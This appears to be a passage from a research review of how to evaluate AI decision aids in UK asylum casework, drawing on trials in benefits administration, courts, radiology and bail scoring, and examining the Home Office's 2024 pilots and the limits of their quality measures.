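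Suppose 70 per cent of unaided adjudicators find the arrest, compared with 90 per cent of those with the complete summary and 25 per cent of those with the faulty one. Two unaided adjudicators will both miss it 9 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for two who share the faulty summary. The overall effect depends on how often the tool actually omits such facts. If it omits them in fewer than 14 per cent of files, the aid reduces both individual and joint misses. If it omits them in more than 31 per cent, the aid increases both. Between those rates, each adjudicator is more likely to find the arrest with the aid, but the chance that both miss it is also higher.

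Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, show how to run such an experiment with working staff. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 questions about food benefits, whose answers two experts had checked. Of the caseworkers, 31 worked alone and 94 saw prewritten chatbot suggestions, between 53 and 100 per cent of which were correct. On questions that the unaided group found easy, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

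Easy and hard files should be spread evenly across the conditions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) shows one way to do this. Participants first judged three patients without AI and then six with it, and the researchers rotated 45 patients so that each appeared equally often among the unaided cases.

Another option is to record each person's answer before and after they see the aid. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 such assessments by pathology experts. In 38 of them, about 7 per cent, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice must have overturned more than 7 per cent of the correct answers it contradicted. Answering first also makes people commit to a view before they see the advice, which a caseworker who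 starts with the summary does not do.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors resisted 92 per cent of wrong advice when they thought the cited sources didn't support it, but only 35 per cent when they thought a source did. Testing a policy search tool with obviously unsupported answers would therefore make adjudicators look far more vigilant than they are. The best source of realistic errors is the tool's own past output, but staff can plant only the errors they have noticed. Adjudicators who know about the test may also check more carefully than usual.

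This test does claimants little harm if the agency uses invented or closed files. Planting errors in open claims would be indefensible, even with a plan to correct them before the decision, because one might be missed.

### Roll-outs, outages and updates

Test files show how adjudicators decide when they know they are being tested. To learn what happens in ordinary work, an agency can introduce the aid to different adjudicators at different times, in random order. If the agency already planned a gradual rollout, randomising the order disadvantages claimants very little, if at all. Claimants whose adjudicators start late miss any benefit of the aid for a while, but also avoid any harm from it during that time.

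In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose giving people the aid and withdrawing it at staggered times, while some people keep it throughout and others never have it. This separates the effect of first using the aid from the effect of getting used to it. A caseworker might check every summary against the transcript in the first week and none by the sixth month. A short trial would then find a benefit that later disappears. Observing people after they lose the aid shows whether it has changed how they work without it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes in behaviour.

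A test that switches the aid on and off at random from case to case can understate the harm the aid does. If the aid gets caseworkers out of the habit of reading transcripts closely, their decisions without it get worse too, which narrows the difference between the two sets of cases.

During the roll-out, the agency should run the aid silently on the unaided group's cases and store what it would have displayed. Suppose it would recommend granting half the claims and refusing the other half:

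| Aid's recommendation | Grant rate if adjudicators don't see it | Grant rate if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 60% | 75% |
| Refuse | 35% | 20% |
| All claims | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The stored recommendations show that the aid moved decisions by 15 points in both directions. A simple comparison would miss this because the overall grant rate is unchanged. For a summary tool, staff could instead record whether each stored summary left out important evidence, then compare the same two groups.

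These results would show that the aid changed decisions, but not whether it improved them. They also can't show directly whether adjudicators make the same errors, because each live claim gets only one first decision. To find out, the agency would have to send a sample of both groups' files to the unaided panel.

Wang and Baiocchi assume that nobody updates the tool during the trial and that one person's access doesn't affect another's decisions. An asylum agency could easily break both assumptions. It would break the second, for example, if a supervisor who uses the aid reviewed the unaided group's work.

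Outages provide an unplanned version of the test, because adjudicators who rely on the aid have to work without it. But a one-day outage might cover only 100 decisions, and at a grant rate of 40 per cent the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Adjudicators may also postpone difficult claims until the aid returns, so the agency should compare all the claims scheduled for that day, not just those decided. Finally, adjudicators who have used an aid for months may no longer work like those who never had it.

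An update changes every adjudicator's aid at once, so a later shift in outcomes could be due to the update or to a new precedent from the same week. Delaying the update for a randomly chosen half of the adjudicators would separate the two effects. The agency can also run the old and new versions on the same stored files, without affecting any claimant, and send the files with materially different outputs to the panel. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can become more accurate on average while more of its remaining errors fall on cases that people also get wrong. They would require a new audit after any material version change.

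### Reversals with a common cause

Appeals can reveal a shared error if many successful ones trace to the same output. An agency would need to record which version of the aid, country note and summary each adjudicator used, and why each reviewer overturned the decision. Suppose reviewers overturn 8 per cent of 10,000 refusals, and 500 of those refusals relied on one country note. About 40 of the 500 would normally be overturned. If 70 are, the excess is about five standard deviations, far more than chance would be likely to produce even if the agency had checked 200 notes.

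The note may still not be the cause of the reversals, because claimants from that country might have better lawyers, or conditions there might have worsened after the first decisions. The agency should compare these refusals with others for the same country and period that did not rely on the note, then read the reviewers' reasons. If many judges point out that the police no longer protect converts, contrary to the note, it is fairly clear that the note caused the errors.

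A lack of clusters is much weaker evidence, because reviewers may have relied on the same note and people without lawyers may never appeal. The method is also slow and hard on claimants, since many people must be wrongly refused and win their appeals before a pattern appears.

The nearest precedents are in public benefits. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over government automation, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their incomes, and Michigan's MiDAS system, which wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud. In both, the challengers got full access to the evidence and succeeded. These systems largely replaced human judgment, so one rule produced many nearly identical mistakes. But an asylum adjudicator writes separate reasons for each refusal, which can make errors from one source look unrelated. Without a log of the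 aid's outputs, a lawyer who sees only one client's letter is unlikely to find the connection.

### Latent-class models

Statisticians can estimate error rates without knowing the right answers by using a latent-class model. The model assumes that each claim belongs to one of two hidden classes, "should succeed" and "should fail", and that each adjudicator has a fixed chance of error in each class. Statisticians then calculate the error rates that best fit the observed pattern of decisions. The basic model requires at least three adjudicators. The decisions of three adjudicators can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each adjudicator and the share of claims that should succeed.

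The method places no burden on claimants if the agency already has several decisions on each file. But the basic model assumes that adjudicators' errors are independent within each class, which is what an agency worried about shared errors needs to test. The aided adjudicators from the start of this section agree with one another 95 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and equally common in both classes, an error rate of 2.6 per cent would produce that agreement. The model's estimate would therefore be 2.6 per cent whether the true rate was 10 or 30 per cent.

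*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) compares latent-class estimates with university records. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three differently worded questions. Of those whose records showed a D or an F, 26.2 per cent denied it when asked directly, but the latent-class model estimated the figure at 2.1 per cent. A graduate who conceals a grade in one answer will probably conceal it in the next, and the model counts the matching answers as correct. Adjudicators who read the same summary may likewise make the same error, which the model would also count as correct.

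With only two decisions per case, the model needs further assumptions. Spencer describes an analysis of 411 burglary and car-theft trials that assumed equal error rates for both crimes. It estimated that judges never convicted an innocent defendant, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. In the earlier jury study, Spencer added the judge's and jury's ratings of the evidence to a similar model, but acknowledged that the model left out the effect of "strong but misleading evidence", which would include a faulty summary.

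More elaborate models allow for some dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) advises researchers to check for leftover correlation between AI judges before assuming independence, and to model any they find. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does something similar for repeated answers from one model. But if every adjudicator makes the same mistake, there may be no leftover correlation, because the model attributes their agreement to the hidden class. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) adds reference raters and assumes that a single common factor explains the shared error, which it calls "load-bearing and untestable". AI judges built on the same base model or prompt would probably violate that assumption.

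An agency would do better to fit the model to one aided and two unaided decisions per file. This is a form of the unaided-panel test that estimates wrongful grants and wrongful refusals separately. Both versions are weak when the panel makes the same mistakes as the aid.

Chen and colleagues offer a more cautious alternative that doesn't require independence. Suppose adjudicators grant 30 per cent of claims, and outside evidence shows that they grant at least 80 per cent of deserving claims and refuse at least 90 per cent of undeserving ones. The share of claims that deserve asylum must then lie between 22 and 37.5 per cent. That evidence is hard to obtain, since results from invented files may not carry over to real claims.

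### What each design can separate

The designs below are ranked by how well they distinguish a harmful shared error from a real improvement. Planting errors is the most reliable method, but it only tests for mistakes the agency thought to plant. The unaided panel covers ordinary claims, but it works only if its members don't share the aid's mistakes.

| Rank | Design | What it can separate | What it can't separate | Cost to claimants |
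|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted errors | Mistakes the aid causes from those adjudicators make anyway | Safe use of the aid from failure to catch errors nobody planted | Almost none on invented or closed files |
| 2 | Unaided panel | Better decisions from uniform mistakes, if the panel is usually right | Correct agreement from errors the panel shares with the aid | Longer waits, and more people reading their testimony |
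| 3 | Clusters of reversals | One faulty source from scattered mistakes | Sound decisions from errors that reviewers repeat or nobody appeals | Wrongful refusals until a pattern appears |
| 4 | Random versions of the aid | Variation due to the software from variation due to adjudicators | Accurate versions from versions with the same fault | None on closed files; a lottery between versions on live ones |
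| 5 | Staggered roll-out | The aid's effect from changes in policy, staff or caseload | Better decisions from worse ones, unless a panel checks them | Delayed benefit or harm for some |
| 6 | Latent-class model of aided decisions | Individual adjudicators' errors from one another, if they are independent | Shared errors from right answers | None beyond collecting the decisions |

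## What have trials of AI aids found about agreement and accuracy?

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few trials in which working adjudicators used a language model on the same real files. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado worked on old claims from people who had quit their jobs. They wrote follow-up questions to the worker or the employer, a step that comes before the decision. In some weeks a language model suggested topics and drafted questions, and in others the adjudicators worked alone. Each claim was assigned to four adjudicators, two with the aid and two without. Six staff, mostly quality reviewers, then compared the drafts in pairs without knowing which ones the model had helped to write.

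The reviewers had no clear preference for aided or unaided drafts. The aid saved an average of four seconds, which could easily be chance, and raised the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3. But two adjudicators said afterwards that the model often helped them find topics. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' unaided drafts well below their colleagues', but their aided drafts about the same.

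This is weak evidence that the aid makes adjudicators more alike. It concerns only two people, and the researchers grouped them by what they said after using the tool. People the tool had happened to help would be more likely to praise it. The reviewers also judged questions rather than decisions. The developers had trained the model on questions by some of the agency's most experienced adjudicators, so it may pass on their blind spots as well as their skill.

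The trial also shows that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Reviewers preferred the model's own drafts to the questions the agency originally sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31 per cent. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56 per cent to 26. Perhaps the adjudicators took more care because they were in a trial, or had more time than usual.

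### When the advice is wrong

In the Los Angeles experiment with questions about food benefits, Gosciak and colleagues controlled which chatbot suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers' accuracy rose from 49 per cent without suggestions to 70 per cent with them. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, 38 per cent of answers were correct without a suggestion, 73 per cent with a right one and 18.5 per cent with a wrong one.

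The researchers did not measure shared errors, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the questions are equally hard, and two caseworkers who see the same suggestion otherwise err independently:

| | One caseworker wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 62% | 38% |
| Right suggestion | 27% | 7% |
| Wrong suggestion | 82% | 66% |
| Chatbot that is right 80% of the time | 38% | 19% |

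The chatbot in the last row is about as accurate as a real one that the researchers tested on the same assessments. A chatbot this accurate would halve the number of questions that both caseworkers get wrong, though their errors would still overlap more than chance predicts (19 per cent instead of 14). A much worse chatbot, wrong on 53 to 64 per cent of questions, would still make each caseworker more accurate but would increase the errors they share.

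An aid that quotes its evidence may be easier to check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested one with 66 law students in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The students reviewed debt cases in which the creditor had asked a Californian court for judgment because the debtor never responded. The aid said whether each legal requirement was met and linked to the relevant passage in the file. Students who had the aid were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and 26 per cent faster.

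The gains were uneven. Aided students caught 95 per cent of the cases in which the creditor asked for more than its complaint allowed, compared with 58 per cent for unaided students. But they caught fewer faulty debtor addresses (67 per cent compared with 75) and fewer unsupported balances (76 per cent compared with 82), though each drop was at most two cases. The answer key came from majority votes among three student annotators who followed the same guidelines, so any misreading they shared would count as correct.

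The published results cover accuracy but not agreement between reviewers. Two reviewers' rate of disagreement can't exceed twice their average error rate. For the date of the last payment, the error rate fell from 22 to 12 per cent, so the maximum disagreement between two students fell from 44 to 24 per cent of cases. Actual disagreement depends on whether the students made the same errors in the same cases. Some cases went to several students in the same group, so the researchers could check this, at least for a small sample.

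The format of an aid can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting alone cut the time they needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone changed neither speed nor quality.

### Judges with a chatbot

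In the largest trial, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani statutes and rulings, along with training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

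Court records were available only by district, so the researchers compared districts with different shares of judges who had the chatbot and the specific training. A district where a fifth of judges had both resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, a rise of 6.3 per cent over the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent.

That is reassuring about whether rulings were rushed, since many careless rulings would probably have led to more appeals. It is weaker evidence about errors, because the figures cover appeals filed, not appeals won, and the researchers expect to wait several years for meaningful data on reversals. Better-written judgments may also deter appeals, as persuasive refusal letters could.

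The judgments seem to have become better written. A language model compared opinions by the same judge from before and after the trial began. It picked the later opinion in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and specific training, and 42 per cent for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers made the same choice as the model 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But a language model may be biased towards prose that another language model helped to write, and general agreement with lawyers does not rule this out. The main results do not cover how much decisions varied between judges, so they can't show whether the chatbot made outcomes depend less on the judge.

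Other experiments put a language model in the judge's place. They show what advice a judge might receive, but not how the judge would use it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy influenced the judges.

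*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment about which place's law governs an accident case. Some versions of the case came with a strict rule and others with a flexible standard. GPT-4.1, by then an old model, always followed the standard but gave the same wrong answer on every run under the strict rule. It therefore followed the law in 50 per cent of cases, close to the judges' 52 per cent. GPT-5 followed the law every time. Both models would have scored perfectly on a test of consistency in the strict-rule cases.

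Models from different companies tend to agree on legal texts too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which used models to supply what legal texts leave unsaid, found that people disagreed with each other much more than models did, even when the models came from different families.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) treats the judges' average sentence as a stand-in for the correct one. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. But distance from the judges' average measures only the noise in sentencing, which is one part of the total error. If all the judges were five years too harsh, a model that copied their average would still get a perfect score.

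### Clinicians reading the same scans

Medicine has many more trials in which several people judge the same cases, and their answers are usually compared with an established diagnosis. In several of these trials, an aid improved both agreement and accuracy. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians read children's X-rays. With the aid, their agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.61, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people. The three junior readers also became better at telling fractures from healthy hips, and their average score rose from 0.735 to 0.818 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

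Less experienced readers of medical images often gain the most from AI aids. In *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model*, junior radiologists' accuracy in classifying pelvic masses rose from 65 to 83 per cent on one set of images, while the single expert's rose from 82 to 86.5 per cent. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, an aid reduced five readers' false alarm rate from 17 to 2.5 per cent and brought their overall scores closer together. The same pattern may hold for lawyers. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that where GPT-4 helped law students, it helped the weakest most.

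Language models had a similar effect in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, where radiologists classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With the model DeepSeek-R1, junior radiologists' agreement with the reference answers rose from 62 to 88 per cent, and senior radiologists' rose from 77 to 92 per cent. The gap between the groups fell from 15 points to 4.5.

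Other trials found no clear rise in agreement. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six radiologists agreed with each other no more when they had AI (kappa 0.573) than when they did not (0.584). This is probably because they hardly used it, since each radiologist's scores were almost identical with and without it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports small rises in agreement in Singapore that could be due to chance.

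An aid can also bring an outlier closer to their colleagues without correcting the more serious mistake. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a dangerous bowel blockage in children. Without AI, one of them correctly cleared only 55 per cent of the children who didn't have it, while the other two cleared 87 and 89 per cent. With AI, the first radiologist cleared about 93 per cent, close to the group's average. But the three found only 48 per cent of the children who did have the blockage, slightly fewer than without AI, although the AI alone found 82 per cent. If an asylum aid worked like this, adjudicators would agree more about weak claims but still refuse about half of the strong ones.

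### Did the readers share fewer errors?

Most of these trials measured agreement or accuracy, and neither measure shows how often people made the same mistake. Only the lung-scan experiments by He and colleagues, which *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) also describes, counted shared errors directly. Novices made fewer of these errors when they had the aid during the task.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. The researchers also examined 86 instances in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of these, so they could recognise many of the AI's mistakes. But the count leaves out any case in which most of them made the same mistake as the AI, so it can't reveal errors they shared with it.

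A large enough gain in accuracy can prove that shared errors fell, even if nobody counted them, because two people can't both be wrong more often than the better of them is wrong. In the neck artery study, junior radiologists working alone differed from the reference answer in 38 per cent of cases and seniors in 23 per cent. If their errors were independent, a junior and a senior would both be wrong in 8.8 per cent of cases. The true rate was probably higher, since the same hard reports tend to mislead both. With DeepSeek-R1, seniors were wrong in 7.75 per cent of cases, so the rate at which both were wrong must have fallen to that level or lower.

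For two equally accurate people, accuracy figures can prove that an aid reduced shared errors only if the error rate with the aid is lower than the square of the error rate without it. Few aids meet this condition. In the debt cases, errors about the last payment fell from 22 to 12 per cent, but they would have had to fall below 4.8 per cent, the square of 22 per cent. Across all the radiologists in the study of pelvic masses, errors fell from 30 to 15.5 per cent, but the threshold was 9 per cent. Shared errors may well have fallen in both studies, but the accuracy figures can't prove it.

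### When adjudicators follow the aid to different degrees

Two judges who receive the same advice may end up further apart because one follows it and the other doesn't. Let p be a judge's own grant rate, g the share of claims the aid recommends granting, and w the share of cases in which the judge adopts its recommendation. If the judge picks those cases without regard to their merits, the new grant rate is:

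(1 − w)p + wg

Suppose a strict judge grants 40 per cent of claims, a generous colleague grants 50 per cent, and the aid recommends granting 20 per cent.

| | Strict judge | Generous judge | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Both follow it in half of cases | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| Strict judge follows it in 80%, generous judge in 10% | 24% | 47% | 23 |
| Generous judge follows it in 80%, strict judge in 10% | 38% | 26% | 12 |

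The gap between the two judges always narrows when they rely on the aid equally. When the strict judge relies on it much more, the gap more than doubles, and when the generous judge does, the generous judge becomes the stricter of the two. These results don't depend on the aid's accuracy. If each judge alone errs in 25 per cent of cases and the aid in 10 per cent, then in the third row the strict judge errs in 13 per cent and the generous judge in 23.5 per cent, so decisions improve on average even though the gap grows.

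People differ in how much they use and follow AI aids. In Los Angeles, how often caseworkers followed the chatbot depended mainly on their general inclination to agree with it rather than on its quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. In Pakistan, use varied with training. Judges with specific training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those with only the general course sent about 25 more. An agency that trained only some of its adjudicators could therefore create a new disparity between them.

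Unequal reliance on an AI aid can be justified. When consultants in the Singapore mammography study disagreed with the AI, they were right in 145 of 319 readings (45%), compared with 278 of 838 (33%) for junior residents. Juniors therefore had much more to gain from deferring to the AI. An asylum agency has no equivalent of a later diagnosis to check decisions against, so it seldom knows which adjudicators should trust their own judgment.

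Learning the outcomes of past cases also affects how much people rely on an aid. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 493 online participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. It found little sign that people trusted an algorithm more if it had agreed with them before, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Participants who had earlier learned whether each defendant was rearrested agreed with the algorithm less afterwards. In one condition, agreement fell from 76 to 66 per cent. The participants were lay people working for small payments, so the size of the effect may be different for adjudicators. But asylum adjudicators hardly ever learn what happened to the people they refused, so they lack one of the few things known to make people more sceptical of an aid.

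Scepticism about an AI's advice is useful only when the advice is wrong. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some situations, because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with what they already knew.

### Bail and sentencing scores

American courts were using simpler aids, such as risk scores, long before language models. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss a court date, based on facts such as age and criminal record. Nielsen and colleagues reviewed the research and found that scores had mostly small effects or none. One analysis they describe pooled 22 studies covering more than 1.4 million people. It first showed a small drop in detention and other restrictive measures, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after the analysts removed the 11 studies with a risk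 of bias.

Kentucky made bail scores mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the state found that the effects faded with time, probably because judges went back to their old habits. A trial of only a few months would have missed this decline.

Virginia gave judges across the state a sentencing score in 2002, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2021) found that the score changed sentences in favor of low-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. But judges applied this common standard unevenly, departing from it more leniently for young defendants and less leniently for Black defendants, and the overall imprisonment rate did not fall. Travis County, Texas, had better results. After it began scoring most defendants in 2013, courts set cash bail less often and detained fewer people before trial, and racial disparities did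 not grow.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, while the other 10 per cent did better. Forcing all the judges to follow the algorithm would have made them more consistent and most of them more accurate, but would also have removed the best judges' corrections.

Two randomised trials have tested the Public Safety Assessment, the main American bail score. One ran for 30 months in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. In a preliminary analysis, Imai and colleagues found that the score had little effect on decisions overall. It tended to widen an existing difference between male and female defendants but did not change the influence of race. In the other trial, in Polk County, Iowa, the score led to more releases without cash bail and more very high bail amounts. Outcomes became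 more spread out, although this doesn't show that judges differed more from one another.

The court studies in this review mostly compare groups of defendants, not judges. Some could not have compared judges. For example, Magesh and colleagues mention an influential experiment on algorithm-assisted decisions that had only one judge.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail researchers can check whether released defendants are rearrested, which is an advantage, but they can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. They call this the selective-labels problem because the judge's decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

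Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 14 of those released. If the court had released the other 30 too, the rearrest rate for the whole group could have been anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the 30 were rearrested, to 44 per cent, if all of them were. A score tested only on the released defendants might look accurate but be badly wrong about the people judges tend to detain.

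Randomly assigning judges helps because it gives them similar mixes of cases. Suppose one judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 14. A more lenient judge, with the same mix of cases, releases 80 of 100, and police rearrest 16. If the second judge releases everyone the first would release, plus ten more, then two of those ten were rearrested. The first judge would therefore have detained eight people who were not rearrested. But if the judges rank defendants differently, they may release different people, and subtracting one judge's totals from the other's no longer isolates those ten.

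A randomised trial of an aid avoids part of the problem by comparing rearrests among all defendants in each group, including those in detention. However, that comparison favours any aid that makes judges detain more people, because people in detention can't commit crimes outside. The results don't show which people were detained unnecessarily.

In asylum cases, outcomes are missing for both grants and refusals. If the adjudicator grants a claim, the person stays, and nobody learns whether they would have faced persecution at home. If the adjudicator refuses it, the person may remain in the country anyway, or return and lose contact with everyone who handled the case, so the harm that follows some wrongful refusals is rarely recorded.

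Suppose an agency grants 40 of 100 claims. Of the 60 people it refuses, 25 return home, and researchers trace five of them. Two have suffered persecution and three are safe. The share of all 100 claimants who would have suffered persecution on return could be anywhere from 2 to 97 per cent. In the bail example, the range was 14 to 44 per cent. Randomly assigning adjudicators, or the aid, would not narrow the asylum range much, because researchers would still have so few outcomes to compare.

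Complete records of what happened to people after their return would still not show which refusals were wrong, because asylum law protects people who face a serious risk of persecution, whether or not they are later persecuted. If an agency refuses and returns five people who each face a one-in-five risk of persecution, and one of them is persecuted, all five refusals may have been wrong.

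## What is known about the AI tools used in UK asylum decisions?

The Home Office seldom learns what happens to people after it refuses them asylum, so it can't check its AI tools against real outcomes. It has instead judged the tools by the time they save and by the scores its own staff give to decisions.

### The tools and who uses them

Asylum Policy Search, the chat assistant for country information, became available to all caseworkers in July 2025. It searches the official country notes and the Home Office's responses to earlier requests for information. Caseworkers must still open the full document. Open Rights Group calls the tool's answers "summaries of summaries", because the notes themselves condense other reports.

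Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said in a parliamentary answer that Asylum Case Summarisation came into use on 27 April 2026. In another answer, published the same day as the first, he wrote that it was not yet in operation. The answers may conflict because officials drafted them at different times.

According to Open Rights Group, both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The government has never publicly named the model (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). In December 2025 the minister said the department was also working on an assistant for writing asylum letters. If the assistant drafts refusals, the judges who hear the appeals will read its wording.

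Caseworkers who have access to a tool don't always use it. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the official who inspects the UK's border and immigration services, includes a July 2025 survey of 252 caseworkers. Only 38 per cent had used the policy search tool, and 56 per cent had used no AI tool. Their opinions of the tools' accuracy are hard to interpret, because 138 people gave an opinion but only 110 had used any AI tool.

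About 15 per cent had used AI tools other than the official two, and most of these people also used policy search. Inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. A trial that compares caseworkers with and without an official tool could understate the tool's effect, because some of the "unaided" group may be using an unofficial chatbot.

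### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
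| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Internal quality scores | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. With the policy tool, they saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The government adds the two tools' savings to get about an hour per case, a figure that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). But the pilots took place in different units, so they didn't test the tools together. Participants also recorded their own data.

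Ministers also say that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth argues that this conflicts with the time saving, because caseworkers would otherwise have spent that time on the transcript. The conflict may be smaller, since people read a long document faster when they already know its outline. Some caseworkers described the summary as a refresher. The pilot can't show how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skipped pages.

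After the first phase, 26 of the 60 caseworkers who had the summary tool answered a survey. Most (77 per cent) said it helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some users said the lack of references limited the time they saved.

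None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the second phase thought that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because caseworkers can't report the effect of an omission they never learn about. The Los Angeles caseworkers who answered questions about food benefits were also poor judges of how accurate their chatbot was.

### What the pilots could not show

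In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The department later dropped this check, so the pilot tested the tool with a safeguard it no longer has. The pilot also couldn't show what caseworkers would do with a summary that specialists had found faulty.

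Suppose caseworkers decide 20 per cent of claims wrongly when they have a sound summary or none, and 40 per cent when they have a faulty one. In the pilot, both groups would have made mistakes in 20 per cent of cases. If 15 per cent of the summaries in everyday use are faulty, the error rate rises to 23 per cent. The Home Office would need about 2,900 decisions in each group, and a way of telling which were wrong, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that rise. It would need far fewer decisions if it planted errors in test files.

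The pilots also couldn't measure disparity between caseworkers, because each caseworker logged too few cases. If different people took part in the two phases of the summary pilot, each logged about three cases on average. At a grant rate of 50 per cent, chance alone would then give individual grant rates a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. If the same people took part in both phases, each logged up to about six cases, and the standard deviation from chance would be 21 points. In the policy search pilot, it would be 22 points with the tool and 19 without.

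If caseworkers' true grant rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation of their observed rates in the summary pilot would have been about 31 points. A tool that removed all of the true disparity would have lowered it only to 28. With 30 people or fewer in the comparison group, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

In the summary pilot, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. Even across all 429 logged cases, the margin of error for a difference in grant rates would be about 11 percentage points either way. If the most common nationality made up a fifth of each group, the margin for that nationality would be about 25 points, so the tool could have had a large effect on those claimants without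 the pilot detecting it.

### How much the quality scores show

The finding that decision quality did not change depends on Calibre, the department's system for scoring its own work. Assessors checked a sample of decisions from each group, but the published evaluation does not give the sample's size. Even if they had checked every logged case in the summary pilot, they could not have ruled out a fall of about 11 percentage points in the share of satisfactory decisions.

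Calibre scores run from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 count as satisfactory, and 5 usually means the outcome was probably wrong. Tuckett calculated that in the year to October 2025, 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory, 40 per cent had serious flaws but a correct outcome, and 6 per cent scored 5. The Home Office's figure for satisfactory decisions was 62 per cent, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers also check the work of the specialists who do the scoring. Only 38 per cent of their checks on decisions gave a satisfactory result.

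Future scores may be even harder to compare with those from the pilots. The department has sent ministers a plan to describe decisions that score 3 or 4 as "correct decisions with errors". On last year's figures, it could then report that 94 per cent of decisions were correct, although only 54 per cent were satisfactory. If the change coincided with an evaluation of the AI tools, the tools could appear to have improved decisions even if their quality hadn't changed.

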